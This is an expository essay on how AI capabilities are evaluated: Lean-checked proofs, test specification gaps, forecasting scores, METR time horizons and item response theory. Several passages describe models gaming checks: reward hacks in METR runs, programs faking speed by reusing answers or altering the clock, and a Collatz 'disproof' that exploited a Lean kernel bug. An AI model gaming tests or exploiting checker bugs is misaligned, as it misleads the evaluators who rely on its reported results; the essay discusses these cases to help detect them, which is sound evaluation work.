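The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but only people can judge whether that statement is the one they meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' blog Xena, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that contains a mistake. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. A model that disproved this version would have found only a mistake in the wording, which shows nothing about Fermat's theorem.

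Checking the statement is harder when it depends on long definitions. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and the definitions behind its formal statement take up about 5,600 lines. The Xena post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions, and it calls Axiom's proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is some evidence, because most mistakes in the definitions would make the classification false and therefore impossible to prove, but it would not reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

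### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis had a much safer statement. It says that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 590 eight-hour days to read at one line a second.

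The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after four checks. The formal statement came from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described such a statement more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody had worded it to suit this proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof file. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the exported file, which contains no code that could run and interfere with them.

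Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the work independently. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines with the same theorem statements, and six checkers accepted it.

So many checkers were used because of real mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. A week-old copy of the main independent checker also accepted the proof, because that copy had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers issued a fix an hour after someone reported the problem.

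Lean now ships with four additional proof checkers, which de Moura lists in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Faults in the software that compiles con-leche could still matter, so its author also produced a version in another programming language. As of *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who led this work, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

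### What a checked proof leaves open

A formal proof can establish a theorem before anyone understands why it is true. Rubinstein used several AI models to draft a guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By November 22 the guide was 265 pages long, but it still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen intermediate claims without proving any of them outright. An evaluator can use the formal proof to determine whether the model proved the theorem, but has to test separately whether the model can explain the proof.

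The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof, which does not confirm the original argument.

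Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five. The paper's own argument therefore still needs an ordinary review, although the mismatches do not cast doubt on the theorem.

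The Lean code released with a paper sometimes omits its main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that covered only other results, according to Xena. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. An evaluator who counted every paper with valid code as a verified success would have overstated the total by up to 15%.

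### Benchmarks of unsolved problems

The kernel can check a proof without a reference solution, so evaluators can set problems that nobody has solved. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures repository collects Lean statements of open problems, which a model can try to prove or disprove. For Epoch AI's open-problems collection, a model submits a checkable object instead of a proof. Neither collection needs an answer key, and a model can't have memorized solutions to problems that are still unsolved.

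A success on such a problem is easy to interpret, but a failure may only mean that the problem has no solution. If 10–40% of the problems in Epoch AI's collection have none, as the estimate cited earlier suggests, a perfect solver would score only 60–90%. Accepting disproofs mostly solves this, since a false conjecture then has a correct answer too.

The human baseline on an unsolved problem is zero, but that baseline is weak if few people have tried to solve it. Thousands of mathematicians have tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while an obscure conjecture may have had only a few hours of work from two specialists. The evaluator should therefore record how much attention each problem has had and search the literature for an overlooked solution.

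Mistakes in the formal statement are also more dangerous here, because nobody has a proof that would expose them. At the time of the Xena post, a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib did not yet contain. If a model solves a famous problem in half a page, the formal statement may be wrong, so the evaluator should check it first.

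The benchmark also changes as models solve its problems. Suppose one model solves 8 of 100 open problems and its developer publishes the proofs. That leaves 92 for the next model. These are probably harder, so solving 8 of them would show greater ability than solving the first 8. To compare the two models fairly, the evaluator has to run both on the same 92 problems with the same computing budget.

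### Tests and measured speed

Running a program against tests shows that it gives acceptable outputs for the tested inputs. The specification gap is the difference between what the tests accept and what the evaluator meant to test. Suppose the task is to sort a list, and the test checks only that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. Checking that the output contains the same numbers as the input closes this gap. Hidden or randomly generated inputs also make it harder for a program to pass by returning stored answers.

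In optimization tasks, the evaluator can measure an improvement without knowing the best possible result. If a program takes 12 seconds and the model's version takes 4, the new version is three times as fast on that machine and those inputs, even if no engineer can explain how to reach 4 seconds. The evaluator should alternate between the two versions over many runs, so that other work on the machine doesn't slow one more than the other.

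A program scored on speed can appear faster because it reuses answers from an earlier run, calculates with less precision or changes the clock. Timing it from a separate process, using new inputs for each run and checking every output prevents most of this. People still have to decide how much rounding error is acceptable and whether the inputs resemble the program's real workload.

Evaluators also need to look for cheating they didn't foresee. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR reviews runs before publishing results. METR runs each model six times on every task, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may contain "reward hacks", in which a model earns the score without doing the intended work, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then examine the flagged runs and agree on any score changes.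 METR also checks whether the model was allowed enough tokens (the units of text it processes), because too low a limit would understate its ability. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

The review can correct only the runs that someone flags. To estimate how many wrongly scored runs go unflagged, the evaluator can plant known cases and read a random sample of the unflagged successes, as in an answer-key audit.

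The evaluator then has to decide how to rescore a cheating run. Counting it as a failure measures how often the model does the work properly under the original conditions. Closing the loophole and rerunning the task shows whether the model can do the work, which matters more when the evaluation is meant to rule out a dangerous ability.

Even when a model doesn't cheat, passing the tests can overstate the quality of its work. METR found that AI agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A METR researcher suggests that such gaps arise partly because developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, and do so extensively. Engineers could estimate the gap by reviewing a sample of passing programs. If 80% of programs pass and engineers would accept 60% of those, the model produces usable work 48% of the time.

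### The Brier score

Evaluators score a forecast against an outcome that becomes known after the model makes the forecast. The usual measure is the Brier score, B = (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Evaluators average the scores over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

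Under this formula, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who gives 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 100% can expect a worse 0.30. Even the best possible forecaster would not score zero, because some events are uncertain. An average of 0.21 could be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another, so scores are comparable only on the same questions or after an adjustment for difficulty.

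We can learn very little about a forecaster from one outcome. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. AI then solved one, the Riemann hypothesis, so the forecast got a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. But events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Alexander also cites a long list of other occasions when forecasters underestimated AI progress, which is better evidence of a fault.

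Results on ForecastBench, the best-known forecasting benchmark for AI, are now usually given as a Brier Index, on which uninformed guessing scores 50% and perfect forecasting scores 100%. The published figures fit the formula 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score, so a Brier score of 0.039 becomes about 80%. Half of the overall result comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half comes from "market" questions, taken from sites where people bet on or predict events.

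People still have to write questions with clear criteria and decide borderline cases. For example, a question about whether a ceasefire will hold until June needs a rule for whether a single shot fired in May breaks it.

### Models against the best human forecasters

The best AI systems are now about level with the best human forecasters on short-range yes-or-no questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, equivalent to about a year of AI progress. By July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from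 Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so a gap like the one observed would be unsurprising if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. That doesn't prove they are equal, since a small sample can hide a real difference. The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. The institute relies on a statistical adjustment that it admits becomes less reliable over time.

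Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in ForecastBench worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. ForecastBench doesn't show how AI compares with a team of superforecasters working in its usual way.

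Another objection is that a model can score well by copying market prices. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The remedy is to score the market price as a competitor. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, did this for the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August 2026. None beat the price after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. On these questions, then, neither the best AI nor the best people have clearly added information beyond the market price.

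Metaculus, a forecasting site, provides a more direct comparison because people and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters outscored the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question on the site's own scale, a difference far from significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

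De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20 a bot held first place in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, and AI agents had five of the top ten positions. Alexander concludes that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions. There is good evidence that they equal them, but whether they beat them depends on the contest.

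An evaluator needs many questions to tell which of two forecasters is ahead. The evaluator subtracts one forecaster's Brier score from the other's on each question and averages the differences. Suppose the average difference is 0.01, which is about seven months of AI progress at the rate just mentioned, and the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The 95% interval is 0.01 ± 1.96 × 0.15/√n, where n is the number of independent questions. It excludes zero only if n is greater than (1.96 × 0.15/0.01)², which is about 860.

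Even with 860 questions, a true difference of 0.01 would reach significance only about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 1,760 questions. Related questions each add less information, so if they come in groups of ten about the same event, with a correlation of 0.2 between differences in the same group, about 2,400 are needed instead of 860.

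### Outcomes in people

In medicine, a patient's later health can show whether a diagnosis was right when experts would disagree about the image. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists supported by AI examined one group's mammograms, and two radiologists without AI examined the other's. The researchers counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, many of which the first reading may have missed.

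Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but they are rare, and even in a trial of this size the difference was not statistically significant.

These two results are partly dependent, because the percentage found at screening is the number of cancers detected there divided by that number plus the cancers that appeared later. Out of every 100 cancers in the group without AI, screening found about 74, and 26 appeared later. A 12% reduction leaves about 23 later cancers in the AI group, so screening must have detected about 95 to reach 80.5% of the total. If the later cancers had stayed at 26, the percentage found at screening would still have risen to about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from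 having fewer later.

Biopsies can confirm that the additional cancers were real, but not that finding them helped the women. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Deciding how many of the additional cancers were this slow takes longer follow-up and medical judgment. The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it doesn't show how accurate the AI would be alone.

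Persuasion is an even clearer case for measuring outcomes, because no expert can write an answer key for the most persuasive message. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are stronger evidence than survey answers, since people may say they agree just to be polite. But a donation shows only that the appeal worked, so evaluators still have to check whether the AI's claims were true and whether donors were later content with their decision.

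### Delay, luck and missing outcomes

Outcomes can arrive too late to be useful. A new system needs 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, and some of the benchmark's questions are about events ten years away. The questions with known answers are mostly short-range, so they provide little evidence about long-range forecasting. The mammography trial had to wait for cancers to appear between screenings, and by then newer systems were available. An evaluator can publish early results from short-range questions but, once enough long-range answers are known, should check whether short-range skill predicts long-range skill.

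Early results are also the most affected by luck. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. Good Judgment notes that three of them had dropped below it by April, as more questions resolved. An evaluator can avoid announcing such a lead by fixing the number of questions in advance.

Selective reporting can make lucky results look typical. If 527 forecasters were all as accurate as the market price, about 26 of them would still appear better in a test with a 5% false-positive rate. The same problem affects unsolved mathematics, even if every announced proof is correct. A developer that tries 500 open problems and publishes five proofs has a success rate of 1%, but readers see only the five successes. If the developer listed every problem and the computing budget before starting, readers could see the failures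 too.

The hardest flaw to correct in outcome scoring is that it neglects work with no clean outcome. ForecastBench scores answers to questions that people have already written, but much of a professional forecaster's work is finding out what the client needs to ask, and a Brier score can't measure the quality of a question. Good Judgment reports that in its trials AI wrote ambiguous questions and wrongly assumed that certain data existed.

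Some useful forecasts can never be scored against an outcome. A government may want to know how a new tax would affect employment, but if it doesn't introduce the tax, there is no effect to observe, and if it does, nobody can observe what employment would have been without it. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is trying to study such questions with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. They can then compare the outcomes of both decisions, but only within the game.

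## Measuring difficulty without human solvers

A proof checker or a follow-up study can show that a model succeeded at a task, but not how hard the task was. The best-known measure of difficulty is how long people need to complete the task. METR bases its time horizons on this measure, but has had to change its method as models moved on to tasks that few people have time to attempt.

### From human time to a time horizon

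METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The geometric mean of 2 hours and 8 hours is 4 hours, compared with an ordinary average of 5, so one very slow person raises it less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR recruits mainly through its staff's professional networks and that recruits must pass a qualifying task in their field. The recruits average about five years of relevant experience.

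METR then runs a model several times on every task and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. One way to write this curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. If k is 1, the odds of success halve each time the human time doubles. A model with a one-hour horizon then has a 33% chance on a two-hour task, 20% on a four-hour task and 80% on a 15-minute task.

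METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a one-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for an hour. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so the model doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of success on every one-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

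Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas independent runs would have agreed about 60% of the time. Running a model eight times on one task therefore yields much less information than running it once on eight different tasks. A more precise horizon estimate requires more tasks, and METR's method requires a human completion time for each.

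### Where the measured tasks ran out

To locate a model's time horizon, an evaluator needs tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It used estimates for 29% of all the tasks in the test.

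Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to about 12. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours and attributes its width to a nearly saturated test. The interval extends much further upward than downward because Opus 4.6 failed so few tasks that a far longer horizon could hardly be ruled out. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

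Timing people on longer tasks would extend the human baseline, but two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 expert hours, or 80 weeks of full-time work for one person. If half of the attempts fail, about a quarter of the tasks will have no successful time to record. If models' time horizons double every four months, doubling the length of the tasks keeps a test useful for only about four more months, and each human attempt takes twice as long.

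### METR's November 2026 update

METR instead relied more on estimates of human times. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that would take a person about a work week, and the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

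That rate fits METR's earlier results. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but on the 228 tasks of version 1.1 it doubled every 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and every 2.9 months for models released since 2024. The new tasks therefore show no sign that the trend has slowed.

An evaluator can check experts' time estimates by asking the same experts to estimate tasks that people have already been timed on. If the experts typically estimate 12 hours for tasks that took 8, the evaluator can divide their other estimates by 1.5. But METR's January data included measured times for only five tasks of eight hours or more, so it provided very little evidence of how well experts estimate a week of work.

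The update also covered work that no program can grade. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the designs went from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5, but that the staff considered none of them useful.

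In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used similar material in September. One of the five tasks in its pre-release test of Opus 5.5 draws on a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated (METR, 2026).

METR can't easily turn such results into a growth rate. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" shows improvement, but the labels don't show whether the next step up will take three months or three years. The update also includes few judgment-heavy tasks. Matt Putz, who co-wrote it, expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

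Models also seem to do worse on ordinary work than their time horizons suggest. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models did less well on tasks its own employees assigned than on METR's original tasks. Faisal describes how the investor Ramez Naam calculated time horizons for real work from internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. At an 80% success rate, they were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly 11 hours and 5 hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

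METR's tasks are unusually tidy, which probably explains part of this gap. They have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, and need little outside context. METR rates each task on sixteen factors that make work messy, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the average as 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8.

Naam's comparison also depends on the 80% horizon, which is less reliable than the 50% one. METR (2026) explains that its curve has only two parameters, so better performance on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Suppose a model improves only on long tasks, and the new fit raises the 50% horizon h from 60 to 70 minutes but lowers the slope k from 1 to 0.7. The 80% horizon drops from 15 minutes to just under 10, even though the model has not become worse at any task. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*,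 argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Even a tenfold error would not explain all of a 33-fold gap.

### How errors in human times affect the results

METR fits its curve as if the human time for each task were known exactly. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes the uncertainty in those times, which widens the horizons' confidence intervals by a modest 14%. Systematic errors matter much more. If every human time is off in the same direction by about as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, all the horizons shift up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could really be about 5 hours or 28.

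There are reasons to expect systematic errors in METR's task times. Its averages leave out failed attempts, and people who failed at a task might have needed longer than those who succeeded, so the averages probably understate how long tasks take. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28–47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for a professional who already knows the project. A two-hour task in its set is closer to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

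The doubling time is much more robust, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. An error that scales all the human times by the same factor doesn't affect it. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 2 hours one year and 8 hours the next, which is two doublings. If the human times should all be 2.3 times as long, the horizons become 4.6 and 18.4 hours, which is still two doublings.

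The trend changes only if the error depends on the length of the task. If the times for short tasks are right but the times for long tasks should be doubled, the second horizon becomes 16 hours. The horizon has then doubled three times in a year, and the doubling time falls from six months to four. METR could have introduced an error like this by giving the hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would finish them unusually fast. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data. Estimated times carry a similar risk, because experts may misjudge a week of work by a larger factor than an hour of work.

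A robust estimate of past growth does not determine future growth. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's data. They matched past growth equally well but produced very different forecasts.

### When human time is a poor guide to difficulty

Even perfectly measured human times would help only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for the 26 models and comparing those estimates with the human times. METR assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. This was roughly true over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes.

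A task that takes people 25 minutes was therefore only slightly harder for models than one that takes 3 minutes. A model whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this flat stretch, they predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than a version of METR's method did, on all twelve measures they used. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which mostly date from the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the finding corrects the history of the trend more than recent readings. But human times in METR's data stop at about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether another flat stretch lies beyond that. If one does, models could need very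 little improvement to go from week-long to month-long tasks.

In some fields, the time a task takes humans barely predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on video understanding, which found a low correlation, and a 2026 paper by Mertens and colleagues, which found the same across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon means little in such fields, however carefully evaluators time people.

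The choice of curve also affects predictions for long tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used an online collection of mathematical puzzles for programmers to compare METR's curve with one in which the success rate decays exponentially as human time increases. The two curves gave almost identical model rankings and similar horizons. But at four times a model's 50% horizon, exponential decay predicts a 6% success rate, while METR's curve with k = 1 predicts 20%. The similar rankings therefore don't show which curve to trust for tasks longer than anyone has timed.

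### Estimating difficulty from the models' own results

Item response theory estimates difficulty without any human times. Psychologists developed this family of statistical models for exams, where they estimate students' abilities and questions' difficulties together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The simplest version, the Rasch model, is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

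where exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by e on every question. This is the Elo formula with a question in place of the opponent, and one point of ability corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

METR's curve has the same form, with k × ln t as the difficulty and k × ln h as the ability. METR fixes each task's difficulty by its human time, whereas the Rasch model infers it from which models succeed. In practice this can make little difference. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated abilities with their own item-response model and rescaled them to fit METR's chart, the results were almost identical to METR's (R² = 0.996). METR's ranking of models therefore seems to depend mainly on which tasks they complete, with the human times used to convert that ranking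 into hours.

An evaluator can use the same formula to place new questions, which nobody has timed or solved, on an existing scale. Suppose model A solves half of a set of equally difficult old questions. The scale has no natural zero, so the evaluator sets A's ability to 0, which makes the old questions' difficulty also 0. Model B solves 88% of them. The formula gives 88% when ability exceeds difficulty by 2, so B's ability is 2.

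B then attempts a set of new questions and solves 27%. That corresponds to a difficulty one point above B's ability, so the new questions have a difficulty of 3. Model A should solve 1/(1 + e³) of them, or about 5%. Psychometricians call this linking, because B's results on both sets connect them. (A protocol in which models criticise one another's answers, covered in a later section, also infers the difficulty of questions.)

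Running A on the new questions tests the predicted score of 5%. With 100 questions in each set, sampling error alone could put that prediction anywhere from about 2% to 10%. If A solves 20%, the two sets probably don't measure the same ability. The error also builds up when an evaluator links a third set to the second and a fourth to the third. If each link adds a similar, independent error, four links have twice the error of one.

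The old questions must be neither trivial nor impossible for the linking model. By the formula, a model that answers 98 of 100 old questions correctly has an ability of 3.9, and one more correct answer raises that to 4.6. A perfect score gives no finite estimate. Accurate linking therefore requires running both sets before models saturate the old one, while the best models still fail a reasonable share of its questions.

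Relying on a single linking model is also risky. Suppose model C, from another developer, solves 88% of the old questions, just as B did, but 60% of the new ones. C's results put the difficulty of the new questions at 1.6, while B's put it at 3. Perhaps the new questions involve more biology, and C's training did too. No single number can then describe how hard the new questions are, so the evaluator should report separate abilities for separate subjects. Using several models from different developers exposes this problem.

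METR faced this problem when it moved to the 228 tasks of version 1.1. It reran 14 models on the new set, so each had a horizon on both scales. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Without these reruns, readers could not have known that the choice of tasks had contributed to the faster trend.

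### What a scale without people leaves out

B's ability of 2 means that its odds of success are about seven times A's on any question that fits the model. The number has meaning only within this scale, so it can't be used to determine whether B could do a junior engineer's job.

Timing people on some of the questions can restore part of this meaning. If the old questions take people an hour each, and the odds of success halve whenever human time doubles, a question with a difficulty of 3 would take people e³ hours, or about 20. This holds only if difficulty keeps rising with time at the same rate. On a flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes, one question could take people fifteen times as long as another of the same difficulty.

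Capability indices do not use a human scale, which lets them cover more benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one number for each model. It can include benchmarks that no one has timed people on, but its points do not correspond to anything a person does. METR also calculates an index, the MCI, in its November update.

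An index is useful for ranking models but is a weaker guide to what they can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

METR reported in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the published measurement came from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. METR had other evidence, but the public report omits most of what its investigators found most informative. On AECI, "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year. Equal gains in points may not be equally useful for research, so the published figure alone cannot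 show that Anthropic's research output has grown twice as fast.

The scale also rates a question as very hard if its answer key is wrong, because every model seems to fail it. If 20 of the 100 new questions are broken in this way, B's 27 correct answers are 34% of the 80 sound questions, which puts the difficulty of those 80 at 2.7, not 3. A perfect model would score 80% on the full set, so its ability would appear to be only about 4.4. A question that weak models answer correctly more often than strong ones is probably faulty. But when no model answers a question correctly, only an audit like those described earlier can determine whether it is faulty or just very hard.

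### Scales that continue past the best person

Some measurements, such as a handicap in Go or a program's running time, remain meaningful after a model has surpassed every human. *TasteVal* applies this idea to research judgment by measuring how much compute a researcher needs to reach a given result.

Each attempt at one of *TasteVal*'s eight tasks allows up to 40 hours of experiments on a single H100, a graphics processor made for AI work. If the best expert needs all 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 20, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2. If their final scores differ, the comparison uses the lower score and the hours the higher scorer took to pass it. The model's overall multiplier is the geometric mean over its runs and then over the tasks.

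Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3, equivalent to reaching the experts' final score in about 17 of the 40 hours. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is probably better than the human baseline, but it is unclear by how much. The baseline is also modest, since only about three people attempted each task.

This ratio also has a ceiling, because a model's multiplier cannot rise any further once the model has passed the experts' final score. *TasteVal* avoids this by comparing newer models with Opus 5.0 instead of with people. If a new model needs half as much computing as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 has a multiplier of 1.5 against the experts, the new model's multiplier is 3. This is another use of linking, so an error in the comparison between Opus 5.0 and the experts carries over to every later model.

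The multiplier applies only under the test's conditions. A value of 2 means half the time on the same hardware. This differs from needing half the hardware, because a longer run gives a researcher more chances to learn from earlier results. The tasks also have quick feedback and easily verified results, unlike much research. The multiplier understates the model's advantage in one respect, because an Opus 5.5 run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

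How fast models appear to be improving also depends on the measure. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. *TasteVal* also compares the models' final scores with the expert's, regardless of how much compute each used. By that measure, the models' performance has doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

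Both results can be right, because scores in this kind of work often rise quickly at first and then level off. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that scores 11% higher than the expert at every point will match the expert's final score after 20 hours. Its lead is 11% in score and twofold in computing time.

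## Grading when experts disagree

Much professional work has no later outcome to check and no single correct answer, so evaluators ask experts to judge it. Experts often disagree. One may have made a mistake, the available information may not settle the question, or the question may have more than one defensible answer.

The answer key should depend on why the experts disagree. Suppose two radiologists disagree about a case. If one overlooked a fracture visible on the X-ray, a third reader will usually notice it, and the key should record the fracture. If a shadow could be an infection or an old scar, and only last year's X-ray would show which, adding readers won't help. The evaluator should find the old image or record the answer as uncertain. If the radiologists agree about the image but recommend different treatments, the key should accept both as long as they are within accepted practice.

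Forcing every case into a single label hides these differences. *Position* (2026), which argues that people construct every ground truth, gives the example of a well-known dataset that labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Nobody knew whether some of the mushrooms were edible, and the dataset no longer shows which ones.

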